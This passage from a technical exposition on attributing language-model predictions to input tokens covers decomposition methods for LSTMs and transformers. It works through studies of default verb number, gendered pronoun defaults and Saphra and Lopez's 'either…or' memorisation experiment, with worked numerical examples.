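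The last column has no total because the shares change when no word is in focus. Under the other sets, the focus gets 0.39, 0.52 or 0.30 from the same product, but each set totals 0.27 once the remainder is included.

### Singular verbs

The experiments used an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. A second language model gave similar results. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues generated the test sentences, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, for *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). The sentences follow the template "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", as in "The boys near the car greet". The verb has to agree with the first noun, but the second may mislead the model.

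Jumelet and colleagues first measured each word's relative contribution to the verb, which is the part of the verb's logit attributed to that word divided by the whole logit. For plural verbs, the subject made the largest contribution, but for singular verbs its contribution was surprisingly low, and words without grammatical number also contributed strongly.

They then ran a pruning test, which discards everything outside the chosen interaction set and checks whether the correct verb form still scores higher than the wrong one. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form scored higher. Figures in brackets leave out the output intercepts (the final bias on the logits).

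| Subject, second noun | Whole model | Subject only (IN) | INTERCEPT | Subject only (¬INTERCEPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 (99.7) | 99.8 (99.8) | 72.7 (88.7) |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 (99.3) | 98.8 (99.8) | 60.5 (83.5) |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 (100) | 0.0 (0.0) | 100 (100) |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 (99.3) | 7.0 (0.5) | 99.8 (100) |

The INTERCEPT column shows that the network's constants favour the singular verb almost regardless of the subject, so they are right for nearly all singular subjects and almost no plural ones. Jumelet and colleagues call this *default reasoning*, meaning that the model predicts one value of a feature (here, singular) unless a specific word in the sentence provides evidence for the other.

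Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. When both nouns are singular, accuracy falls from 99.2% for the whole model to 93.0% for the subject alone, which they take to confirm that the model relies on information outside the subject. But the subject alone reaches 99.7% without the output intercepts, so the fall comes from those intercepts, which on average favour plural verbs. A singular subject also contributes to the prediction itself, since it still favours the singular verb in 88.7% of these sentences when all intercepts are removed.

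The gates favour the singular, which is odd because the plural verb forms in the test occurred over five times as often in the training text. But Lakretz and colleagues point out that the English plural form is also the infinitive and the form used with "I" and "you". The count presumably includes those uses, so we can't infer from it which form is more common after a noun like "boy".

### He and she

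To study gender, Jumelet and colleagues adapted templates from WinoBias, a collection of sentences about people in stereotypically male or female jobs. A typical sentence begins "The father likes the woman, because" and continues with "he" or "she". They made 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns, and another set with job titles such as "doctor" and "nurse". Since either pronoun can be correct, they examined which nouns contributed to which pronoun instead of measuring accuracy.

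Their first measure subtracts a noun's relative contribution to "she" from its relative contribution to "he". Female nouns favoured "she" and male nouns favoured "he", but the effect was much stronger for female nouns. The measure can misidentify which pronoun a word favours. Suppose a word adds 2 to the logit of "he" and 1.5 to the logit of "she", and the full logits are 10 and 6. The word favours "he", but its relative contributions are 0.20 and 0.25, which looks like a preference for "she". Adding 10 to every logit changes no probability, but it changes the relative contributions to 0.100 and 0.094, which reverses the result.

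The pruning test compares the scores directly and avoids this problem. The table shows how often "he" scored higher than "she".

| Nouns in the sentence | Whole model | Subject only (IN) | Same, no output intercept | INTERCEPT, no output intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two male nouns | 100% | 100% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Two female nouns | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Two stereotypically male jobs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.0% |
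| Two stereotypically female jobs | 84.6% | 92.8% | 75.6% | 89.2% |

A female subject's own contribution almost always favours "she", but it is usually too small to outweigh the difference between the output intercepts, which are 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". All else equal, that gap of 1.66 would make "he" about 5.3 times as probable as "she". Unlike the singular default, the default to "he" matches word frequency, since "he" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text. Even with two stereotypically female jobs, the whole model gave "he" the higher probability in 84.6% of sentences.

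### Credit that belongs to no token

Suppose that after "The boy near the car" the logit of "greets" is 3 higher than that of "greet", and that 2 of this difference comes from the intercepts and 1 from "boy". A method that has to divide the whole difference among the five tokens will wrongly attribute the intercepts' share to them. It may attribute all 3 to "boy", which would look sensible but overstate that token's contribution. Attribution methods therefore need a separate term for what the model would predict regardless of these tokens, such as the leftover bias term in the token-wise decomposition of 2023.

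Shapley values deal with this by dividing only the change from the baseline among the tokens. In the earlier two-token example, they left 0.05 of the 0.90 unassigned. If the model had given the target 0.80 with neither token present, they would have divided only 0.10.

By default, the model prefers "greets" to "greet". The probability of "greets" itself still depends on the sentence, because a verb is likely only after a phrase that needs one. The INTERCEPT set doesn't fully separate the default from the influence of the sentence, since it includes content from the intercepts that passes through gates opened by the words.

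### Another convention, another method

The singular default remains when GCD splits the gates differently. Jumelet and colleagues repeated the tests with the bias always first in the averaging, as in the original CD. INTERCEPT again favoured the singular verb almost every time, with 100% accuracy after singular subjects and at most 0.5% after plural ones in the same four conditions. Without intercepts, accuracy for singular subjects still depends heavily on that order, as it did in the short sentences.

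The asymmetry between singular and plural subjects also depends on the choice of interaction set. IN attributes products of the subject and an intercept to the subject, which makes a singular subject look nearly as good as a plural one. The asymmetry becomes large only when the analyst counts the intercepts separately.

Swapping a singular subject for a plural one, or the reverse, can't reveal a default preference for one verb form. Let $d$ be the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's logit when nothing in the text indicates number. A singular subject adds $s$ to this difference and a plural subject subtracts $p$. The difference is $d + s$ after "boy" and $d - p$ after "boys", so a swap changes it by $s + p$ in either direction and $d$ cancels out.

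*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) makes this swap in GPT-2, a transformer. The paper's total effect equals $e^{s+p} - 1$ in the notation above and is the same whichever form comes first. It ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject, so the subject clearly matters, but the total effect gives no information about $d$.

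Finlayson and colleagues also compared how strongly GPT-2 favoured the correct verb after singular and plural subjects, and the margin was always larger for plurals. They suggest that plural verbs may be GPT-2's default and cite Jumelet and colleagues for the same finding in LSTMs, although that paper found the opposite. A larger plural margin doesn't show that the default is plural. Suppose the model favours the singular verb by $d$ logits by default, and a singular or plural subject adds $s$ or $p$ logits in favour of its own verb. The singular margin is then $d + s$ and the plural margin is $p - d$. With $d = 1$, $s = 1$ and $p = 5$, the singular margin is 2 and the plural margin is 4, even though the default is singular.

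Separating $d$ from the rest requires blocking the information about number. Using the same LSTM and sentences, Lakretz and colleagues came close to this by setting one hidden unit at a time to zero. Of the two units that stood out, zeroing the "plural" unit lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3% when both nouns were plural, while zeroing the "singular" unit lowered it by less than 10 points when both were singular. We would expect this difference if the model predicted singular by default, though the second singular noun may also have helped keep accuracy high.

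However, when the subject was singular and the second noun was plural, switching off the singular unit reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%, roughly chance. The default may be enough for "The boy near the car greets", but "The boy near the cars greets" depends on the network storing the fact that "boy" was singular. INTERCEPT gets 98.8% of such sentences right only because it discards the influence of "cars", so its accuracy overstates what the default can do in the working model.

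### Defaults in transformers

The best evidence on grammatical number in transformers comes from *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026), which used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a large list. In the token embeddings of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, almost all the features that affected verb number were active on plural nouns, and only one, in Llama, marked singular nouns. Pythia also has an output feature that selects singular verbs by default, and plural nouns suppress it.

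They then gave one feature in a plural sentence the value it has in the matching singular sentence, and the reverse, and measured how much of the difference in verb preference this removed. For sentences like "The man that the dog sees", the results for each model's strongest feature were:

| Model | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
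| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Removing the plural mark worked better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama. Interactions could explain part of this. Pythia had eight such features for these sentences, and their separate effects summed to 3.60 for removal and 0.79 for addition. The earlier two-token example showed the same pattern.

Behavioural results also point to an asymmetry between singular and plural subjects. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that a misleading plural noun made a wrong plural verb 2.4 bits less surprising after a singular subject, or about five times as probable. The corresponding effect after plural subjects was much smaller.

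Transformers also have a default based on word frequency. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traced it to bias parameters near the output of BERT and GPT-2. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found it in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia as a single direction in the space of final hidden vectors. Splitting the final vector along this direction gives

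$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(w)^{\lambda} \, L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

where $p_{\text{prior}}$ is close to the token's frequency in the training text, $L_{\text{context}}$ is the factor from the rest of the vector, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the prior. If "he" is four times as frequent as "she", the prior adds 1.39 to its lead in logits when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.69 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

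Liu and colleagues found that $\lambda$ falls as a coherent passage goes on but stays high if they shuffle the passage's tokens. It also rises when the prompt becomes vaguer, for example from "In the Louvre" to "In this world". The frequencies come from training, but the context determines how much they count, so even this default isn't fully independent of the input. The default also can't easily explain a preference for singular verbs, because singular verb forms are rarer than plural ones.

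The masculine default is easy to observe in translation, because the target language often requires a gender that the English doesn't specify. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama2 and TowerBase used the masculine form for about 85% of professions when the sentence gave no clue to gender. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) reports that translation models often kept the masculine form for a stereotypically male profession even when the sentence explicitly indicated gender with "she".

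Further training can weaken or strengthen this default. TowerInstruct, an instruction-tuned model, used feminine forms for about 25% of professions in the neutral sentences. In models that describe images, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that alignment training amplified an asymmetry already present in the base model. For most occupations, those models defaulted to male when the picture was unclear, even where their internal representations leaned female.

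## A memorised phrase or a learned rule in the "either … or" experiment

A model may predict "or" after "Either Socrates is mortal" because it has learned the rule that "or" follows "either", or because it memorised the whole phrase during training. Saphra and Lopez built an artificial language in which a model that had learned the rule would behave differently on new text from one that had memorised phrases. They then used CD to look for the rule inside a network that seemed not to have learned it.

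### An artificial "either … or"

The training text has one million tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, so an ordinary token normally doesn't help predict the next one. Saphra and Lopez insert 1,000 instances of a rule into this text. Each instance consists of an opening symbol α, $k$ ordinary tokens and a closing symbol ω. Neither symbol occurs anywhere else. α stands for "either" and ω for "or", but the artificial rule is stricter than the English one, because exactly $k$ tokens always separate the two symbols. The network is an LSTM with one layer of 200 units.

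The spans come from a list of 100 random phrases, and each phrase appears in the rule 10 times. Saphra and Lopez train networks on two versions of the text. In the *unfamiliar* version, the phrases occur only inside the rule. In the *familiar* version, each phrase also occurs 1,000 times elsewhere, enough for the network to memorise it.

In the familiar version, with spans of eight tokens, the extra occurrences take up 100 × 1,000 × 8 = 800,000 tokens, so memorisable phrases make up about four fifths of a million-token text. α is a perfect clue to ω in both versions, but the phrase is a much weaker clue in the familiar one. There, ω follows only 10 of a phrase's 1,010 occurrences, or about 1%, whereas in the unfamiliar version it follows practically every time, because a long random phrase almost never recurs by chance.

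There are two test sets. One puts the old phrases between α and ω, and the other puts new random tokens there.

### Fast learning, then failure on new spans

On the old spans, the network with familiar phrases learned to predict ω sooner than the network with unfamiliar phrases. In the April version of the paper, Saphra and Lopez add that the familiar-phrase network's best performance was lower, and that it deteriorated with too much training.

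The network with familiar phrases never learned to predict ω on random spans. The other network generalised better, although both had seen α followed by only 100 different phrases. On this evidence alone, the first network seems to have memorised each sequence from α to ω as a whole.

Saphra and Lopez then ran CD on the random spans with only α in focus and applied the softmax to α's part of the logits. This partial prediction favoured ω at the right position, even in the network whose full output did not. The preference also appeared earlier in training in that network than in the one with unfamiliar phrases.

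Next they widened the focus one token at a time, using $k = 8$ and keeping the prediction at the same place, after the span. They first put α alone in focus, then α and the first token of the span, and so on. In the network with unfamiliar phrases, α alone was enough to give ω a high probability, but in the network with familiar phrases, the probability rose substantially with each token added, up to the end of the span.

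Saphra and Lopez conclude that the second network relies on interactions between α and the span. They argue that the span alone can't account for the prediction, because it is a worse clue to ω in the familiar text than in the unfamiliar one. In a separate experiment, they varied the length of the span and the number of rule instances. With longer spans, the network needed more instances to learn the rule, and CD gave ω an extremely low probability when only the span was in focus.

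### Decompositional interdependence

To measure these interactions, Saphra and Lopez introduce *decompositional interdependence* (DI). Let $h_A$ be the part of the hidden state that CD assigns to a group of words $A$ when $A$ is in focus, let $h_B$ be the same for a second group $B$, and let $h_{A \cup B}$ be the part it assigns when both are in focus together. Then

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert_2}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert_2}$$

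where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the length of a vector. All three parts come from the hidden state at the last word of the two groups. For α and its span, that is the state from which the network predicts ω.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and CD gives $h_{A \cup B} = (0.3, 0.4)$, $h_A = (0.2, 0.1)$ and $h_B = (0.1, 0)$. The separate parts sum to $(0.3, 0.1)$, which leaves $(0, 0.3)$ unexplained. This difference has length 0.3 and $h_{A \cup B}$ has length 0.5, so DI is 0.6. DI would be 0 if the separate parts summed exactly to the joint part. Saphra and Lopez expect high values for idioms such as "piece of cake", whose meaning doesn't come from the separate words, and lower values for "slice of cake".

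On the old spans, DI between α and the span was substantially higher in the network with familiar phrases, and it increased throughout training. Saphra and Lopez show this in curves but give no table of values, so their argument depends on the gap and the trend.

DI has two limitations that affect how much this result can show. The first is that it doesn't distinguish between kinds of interaction. DI is 1 when neither group contributes anything alone ($h_A = h_B = 0$), but also when each group alone would contribute everything that the two contribute together ($h_A = h_B = h_{A \cup B}$). This ambiguity probably doesn't explain the gap between the networks, though. The unfamiliar text is where α and the phrase are each sufficient to predict ω, so redundancy should have raised DI there, but DI was lower.

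The other limitation comes from CD's convention of splitting interactions inside an activation function evenly, which means that $h_A$ and $h_B$ already contain half each. If the inputs of 2 and $-1$ in the earlier sigmoid example come from $A$ and $B$, their shares are 0.42 and $-0.19$, which sum to 0.23. With both groups in focus, the share is also 0.23, so the interaction of 0.08 doesn't show up in the comparison. When there are no other words, DI therefore includes interactions from the multiplications in the LSTM but not those that arise directly in the gates' activation functions.

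The April version applies the same formula to the logits. The choice could matter, because a hidden state may contain a lot of information that barely affects the next token.

### From failure to scaffolding

The argument runs as follows:

1. The network with familiar phrases fails on random spans, so its prediction of ω depends on the span.
2. It may have failed because it memorised whole sequences and never learned that α predicts ω.
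3. But CD shows α favouring ω even when the span is random, so the network did learn the link.
4. The wider focus and the high DI show that this link is bound up with the memorised phrases.
5. The network therefore used the phrases as a *scaffold*, learning the short sequences first and building the longer rule on top of them.

The failure on random spans is the most secure finding here, because it concerns the network's actual output on a changed input and doesn't depend on CD. Besides whole-sequence memorisation and a hidden general rule, another possible explanation is a narrower rule: predict ω when α is followed by a complete known phrase. A network with this rule must keep α in its state and recognise the end of the phrase, but it doesn't need to count $k$ tokens. It would be right every time on the old spans and fail on random ones, where no known phrase ends.

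This narrower rule is arguably closer to English than the one Saphra and Lopez had in mind, because "or" becomes likely in English when a clause is complete, not after a fixed number of words. The rule also explains why α and the span interact, since both conditions have to hold. In the unfamiliar text, each phrase appears too rarely for a network to recognise its end easily, so counting from α may be easier.

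The faster learning gives little support to scaffolding, as Saphra and Lopez accept. During training, the error at ω has to travel back through every state in the span to reach α. In a simple recurrent network, let $s_0$ be the state after α, $s_k$ the state after the last token of the span, and $E$ the error at ω. The signal that reaches α is then a product with one factor for each token in the span:

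$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial s_0} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial s_k} \cdot \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial s_{k-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_1}{\partial s_0}$$

The tokens in the span also send back errors. A random token is unpredictable, so its error stays large and can drown out the signal from ω. In a memorised phrase, the errors are small once the network has recognised the phrase. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that predictable spans produce smaller gradients. They turn to DI because the rule could be easier to learn across a familiar phrase just from the reduced noise, whether or not the network builds anything on the phrase.

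The probability curve for the widening focus is also less informative than it looks. Once α and the whole span are in focus, only the earlier text and some of the bias terms remain outside it, so the CD probability should be close to the network's real one. On old spans the real probability of ω is high, so the curve should end high too. The experiment adds only the low starting point, where α is alone in focus. A curve that starts low and ends high fits the scaffold and the narrower rule equally well.

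Saphra and Lopez don't report DI between a familiar phrase and an ordinary token in front of it. This comparison is important because a network that has memorised a phrase might combine it nonlinearly with whatever token comes before it. If DI were as high in that case as it is between the phrase and α, we would learn from the result how the network stores phrases, but very little about how it learned the rule.

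### Does α's share depend on the span?

The main objection concerns the claim that α favours ω even when the span is random. This result is the only evidence that the network learned a link between α and ω that doesn't require a known phrase, and it comes entirely from CD.

CD's result can be very different from the network's output. The vocabulary has 1,002 tokens, including α and ω. Suppose α's part of the logits is 9 higher for ω than for every other token, and the remainder is 9 lower. The softmax of α's part gives ω a probability of 0.89, but the two parts cancel to make the full logits all equal, so the network gives ω a probability of about 0.001. Saphra and Lopez would say that this network has learned the rule and that the unfamiliar span interferes with it.

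But α's part depends on the span, because the share CD assigns to the words in focus changes with the words around them. "α alone" therefore means α as processed through one particular span. If a random span happens to increase α's share, CD will measure a stronger link than the network would show with a different span.

CD can even credit α with information that the network has erased. Suppose α leaves a value of 1 in the cell state, and every token of a random span nearly closes the forget gate. The bias contributes 3 to the gate's input, the random token contributes $-5$, and α contributes nothing, so the gate's value is $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. With the bias first, as in the original CD, the bias's share of this value is $\sigma(3) = 0.95$ and the random token's share is $-0.83$. CD multiplies α's value by the bias's share. After one token, CD assigns 0.95 to α and $-0.83$ to the remainder,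 while the cell contains 0.12.

After eight such tokens, the cell contains about 0.00000004, but CD still assigns 0.68 to α and $-0.68$ to the remainder. (If CD averages over all orders and gives the constant $\sigma(0)$ to the bias, α's part is 0.14, still far more than the cell contains.) The softmax of α's part could then favour ω even though the network has no usable trace of α left.

These values are invented, and the trained network may not behave this way. But one might expect this behaviour from a network that learned the narrower rule and discards α when the next tokens don't belong to a known phrase. CD would then show a link that doesn't affect the prediction, and the third step of the argument would fail.

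A token swap could settle this. An experimenter would replace the α in front of a random span with an ordinary token, measure how the logit of ω changes relative to the other logits, and then do the same with an old phrase. Choosing a baseline is usually difficult, but it is hardly a problem here because the training text contains many ordinary tokens followed by random text and, in the familiar version, by known phrases.

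Suppose that after α and a random span, the logit of ω is 3 below that of every other token. If replacing α lowers it to 10 below, α was adding 7, and the network has learned something about α that carries over to new spans. If the logit stays at 3 below, α has no effect there and CD's result is misleading. The comparison has to use logits because the probabilities in the first case, about 0.00005 before the replacement and 0.00000005 after, would both look like zero on an ordinary plot.

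A further test would keep α fixed, replace one random span with another, and recompute α's share under CD. If the share hardly changed, that would answer the objection that it depends on the span, though it wouldn't rule out credit for erased information. Another test would replace only the first half of an old phrase. If the network still predicted ω, the end of the phrase would be enough for the prediction, which would favour the narrower rule over memorisation of the whole sequence.

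In her doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, Saphra (2021) discusses the sampling variant of CD (SCD), which averages over alternative surroundings. She suspects that SCD would obscure the effects the paper measures, since several experiments are about how attribution changes when the text changes. That is a fair reason to keep CD for some of the measurements. But the claim about α alone needs a share that doesn't vary with the span, so SCD would suit it better.

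The thesis also acknowledges that the paper offers no causal evidence for scaffolding. Saphra writes that getting such evidence would require interfering with the scaffolding and seeing whether the network then learns linguistic properties in a different order. The token swaps wouldn't provide it, because they test what a trained network uses, not how it came to use it. An experiment on training could withhold the phrases' other occurrences until halfway through and see whether the network also learns the rule late. It would have to keep the noise in the gradients equal, or the simpler explanation for the speed would remain possible.

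Recurrent models trained on short sequences before long ones tend to learn faster at first but end up worse than models trained on shuffled data. Saphra and Lopez suggest this might happen because a model that already represents short phrases well learns long-range rules quickly but in a form that doesn't generalise. They warn that the phrases in their experiment are predictable only by memorisation, whereas natural language is predictable in other ways, so the same thing may not happen with real text.

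### Interdependence and syntax in English

Saphra and Lopez also measured DI in English, using a one-layer LSTM with 400 units trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran the model on sentences from a treebank, a corpus in which linguists have marked the grammatical links between words. The *syntactic distance* between two words is the number of these links on the path between them.

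In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the word "trick" is next to both "student" and "questions". It is one grammatical link from "questions", which it modifies, but three from "student", because the path runs through "questions" and "asked". The two pairs should have similar DI values if DI reflects only how close words are in the text, but "trick" and "questions" should have a higher value if it reflects grammar.

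DI fell as words got further apart in the text, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs at the same distance. They also separated open word classes, such as nouns and adjectives, from closed ones, such as determiners and prepositions, because closed-class words are often followed by something predictable. Within these groups, average DI broadly decreased as syntactic distance increased. The pattern was clearer for words further apart in the text.

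This fits the idea that an LSTM combines words along grammatical lines, but the synthetic experiment suggests another explanation. In that experiment, DI rose because a phrase was frequent, and the language had no grammar beyond one rule. Words that are close in the syntax tree also tend to occur together often, as "trick" and "questions" do. Saphra and Lopez found no clear relation between DI and the frequency of single words, and dividing words into open and closed classes partly controls for predictability. But this division puts a pair of nouns in the same group whether the pair is a fixed phrase or a new combination, so the English results may partly reflect memorised phrases.

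Interaction scores also need checking on models whose rules are known. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) trained models to perfect accuracy on artificial grammars and tested whether various interaction methods recovered the rules. Some did, but only in specific configurations.

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, looked for the link with syntax in two transformers: GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They measured interactions by intervention, replacing one token, the other, or both with a padding token. If $\phi(X)$ is the output after replacing the tokens in $X$, their score is

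$$\frac{\lVert \phi(\emptyset) - \phi(A) - \phi(B) + \phi(A,B) \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(\emptyset) \rVert_2}$$

For the two-token example at the start, the score is $0.65/0.90 = 0.72$, counting only the target's probability. The score doesn't depend on CD's conventions, but it does depend on the padding token used as a baseline.

Among tokens at the same distances in the text, interactions again decreased with syntactic distance wherever the correlation was statistically significant. The relation was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, so the evidence is weaker for models that predict the next token. Singhvi and colleagues also tested the earlier suggestion about idioms and found that, in BERT, tokens in the same fixed expression interacted more than the average pair at all distances. In GPT-2, they did so mainly when the tokens were further from each other and from the predicted token.

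But familiarity doesn't always increase interaction. In BERT, pieces of the same word interacted less than other pairs, which Singhvi and colleagues attribute to how predictable the pieces are in context. In Saphra and Lopez's LSTM, by contrast, predictable phrases had higher DI with α. The models and measures differ too much to say which result is typical, but a high interaction score isn't a general sign that a model has memorised a phrase.

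## Splitting a transformer's prediction token by token

Most of a transformer's computation is addition and matrix multiplication, which are as easy to split as they were in the LSTM. Three operations are harder to split: the softmax that sets the attention weights, the division that normalises each vector, and the activation function in the feed-forward network. A common solution is to run the model once, record the attention weights, the divisors and the slopes of the activation functions, and treat them as constants. The rest of the computation is linear, so the final vector becomes a sum of one vector per input token and one for the model's biases.

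### One layer, step by step

Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler derive this sum in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*. They write the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ as

$$r_i^l = \sum_{k=1}^{i} r_{i,k}^l + b_i^l$$

where $r_{i,k}^l$ is the part from token $k$ and $b_i^l$ is the part from the biases. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token's embedding (the vector that represents the token and its place in the text), so all the other parts are zero.

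A layer begins by normalising the vector. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a trained scale and adds a bias. The mean can be subtracted from each part separately, but the parts' standard deviations don't add up to that of the whole vector. Oh and Schuler therefore divide every part by the whole vector's standard deviation.

Suppose the vector is (4, 0), the sum of (3, 1) from token A and (1, −1) from token B. Its mean and standard deviation are both 2, so without the trained scale and bias it normalises to (1, −1). Each token's part becomes (0.5, −0.5), which gives them equal credit. Without B, the vector would be (3, 1) and the model would divide by 1 instead of 2, which also gives (1, −1). B therefore gets half the credit even though removing it doesn't change the result.

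Attention comes next. Each head $h$ at position $i$ takes a weighted sum of the normalised vectors at positions $j$, with weights $\alpha_{ij}^h$, and multiplies it by a matrix $V_h$. If we keep the weights from the run, token $k$'s part of the attention output is

$$a_{i,k} = \sum_h V_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^h \, n_{j,k}$$

where $n_{j,k}$ is token $k$'s part of the normalised vector at position $j$. A position and its token are different things here. After the first layer, the vector at "mortal" in "Either Socrates is mortal" may already contain a part from "either", so a head that attends to "mortal" can pick up information from "either". Attention weights alone don't reveal this, but the decomposition keeps the parts separate.

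The residual connection then adds each token's part of the attention output to the part it already had. The layer normalises the result again and passes it to the feed-forward network, which computes one number $y$ for each hidden neuron, applies an activation function $\sigma$, and multiplies the results by another matrix. Oh and Schuler replace the activation function with its tangent at the value of $y$ in the actual run:

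$$\sigma(y) = s\,y + t, \qquad s = \sigma'(y), \qquad t = \sigma(y) - \sigma'(y)\,y$$

Each token's part of $y$ is multiplied by the slope $s$, and the intercept $t$ is added to the bias part. For example, the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, returns 0.84 for an input of 1, where its slope is 1.08. If that input is the sum of 3 from token A and −2 from token B, then A's part of the output is 3.25, B's part is −2.17 and the bias part is −0.24.

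A second residual connection adds these parts to the running totals, and the next layer repeats the process. After the last layer, a final normalisation and the unembedding matrix turn each part into a share of the logits, $z'_{i,k}$. The shares and the bias term add up exactly to the model's logits, because every step preserves the value from the run and only divides it into parts.

### Taking away one token's share

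To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its share from the logits before applying the softmax:

$$P(w_{i+1} \mid w_{1..i \setminus \{k\}}) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_i - z'_{i,k})$$

In the earlier three-token example, where the logits were 2, 1 and 1, subtracting a share of 3, 0 and 0 lowers the probability of "or" from 0.58 to 0.06. Oh and Schuler's importance measure, ΔLP, is the resulting drop in base-2 log probability, here 3.2 bits. Saphra and Lopez instead use CD to keep the share of the words in focus and discard the rest.

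Like the CD probability, this isn't what the model would predict after reading the text without token $k$, because the remaining shares still depend on attention weights, divisors and slopes from a run that included the token.

ΔLP correlated only weakly with attention weights and with the size of gradients. To find out what kinds of words have high ΔLP, Oh and Schuler ran the version of Meta's OPT model with about 125 million parameters on annotated English text. They paired each predicted word with the context word that had the highest ΔLP, which gave 162,882 pairs. They fitted a regression to these ΔLP values, controlling for the word's place in the text, the distance between the two words and the probability of the predicted word.

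They added four predictors one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the fit. Two use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. The other two record whether the words have a direct grammatical link (a dependency) and whether they refer to the same thing (coreference), as "Socrates" and "he" might.

| Predictor, in order of entry | Gain in log-likelihood | Coefficient in the final model |
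|---|---|---|
| PMI of neighbouring words | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| PMI within documents | 3,195 | 1.29 |
| Grammatical dependency | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| Coreference | 26 | 0.12 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together, as "wedding" and "groom" do. The gains probably overstate the difference between collocation and grammar, because a predictor added early is credited with the variation it shares with later ones. Judged by the coefficients, which are on a common scale, dependency is not far behind collocation. Coreference contributes little on either measure, though a rare relation can't explain much of the total variation even if it matters a lot where it occurs.

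Another experiment tested whether the words with the highest ΔLP were grammatically linked to the predicted word. They were in 56.2% of cases, compared with 29.2% for random earlier words from the same sentence. The figure rose to about 80% for adjectives with their nouns and for compound nouns, and these pairs also had the highest PMI. Verbs with their direct objects reached 70.4% despite a low PMI, which is the best evidence for something beyond collocation.

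For coreference, the word with the highest ΔLP belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing in 38.2% of cases, compared with 28.7% for the most recent word of the same part of speech. ΔLP did better than this baseline on singular names (61.2% against 23.2%), which often repeat an earlier word exactly, but worse on personal pronouns such as "she" (26.6% against 36.8%).

### DecompX and the biases

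*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar decomposition to BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. These models are fine-tuned to classify text, so the scores explain a class such as "positive review" instead of a next token.

Earlier methods often reduced each layer's flow of information to a table of single numbers and multiplied the tables together, which loses the direction of the vectors. For example, a token might add a large vector to another position that the next layer's matrices then map to zero. DecompX, like Oh and Schuler's method, carries the full vectors through the network, and it continues through the final classifier.

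It also freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, but it replaces each activation function with the straight line from the origin to the point the neuron reached in the run, with slope $\sigma(y)/y$, instead of the tangent at that point. For the GELU neuron above, the slope is 0.84, so A gets 2.52 and B gets −1.68, with no intercept left over. For a ReLU, this line and the tangent are the same.

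DecompX divides the biases among the tokens as well. If $b$ is a bias vector and $v_k$ is token $k$'s part of the vector it is added to, the token receives the fraction

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot v_k|}{\sum_m |b \cdot v_m|}$$

The token scores then add up to the model's whole score for a class, but no separate term remains to show defaults like the preference for singular verbs.

On SST-2, a two-class version of the film review data, Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens with the highest scores and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. The average drop across different amounts of masking was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI (an earlier method that uses tables of numbers) and 0.340 for integrated gradients. DecompX also came first on the other three datasets. Its performance fell more when the final classifier was left out of the decomposition than when the feed-forward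 networks were, and leaving out the biases made only a slight difference. The researchers didn't test models that predict the next token, such as GPT-2.

### What frozen attention leaves out

A token can affect a prediction through the information an attention head reads from it and by changing where the head attends. A decomposition that holds the attention weights fixed captures only the first effect.

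Consider a single attention head that gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose that the values it reads from them are 2 and −1. Its output is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7$$

The first token's share is 1.8 and the second's is −0.1. If we remove the first token, all the attention moves to the second, and the output becomes −1. The effect of the first token is therefore $1.7 - (-1) = 2.7$, which is 1.5 times its share. The extra 0.9 comes from the second token, whose contribution changes from −0.1 to −1 when it receives all the attention.

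In general, if a token has weight $\alpha$ and value $v$ and the head's output is $o$, removing the token and letting the other weights grow in proportion has the effect

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}(v - o)$$

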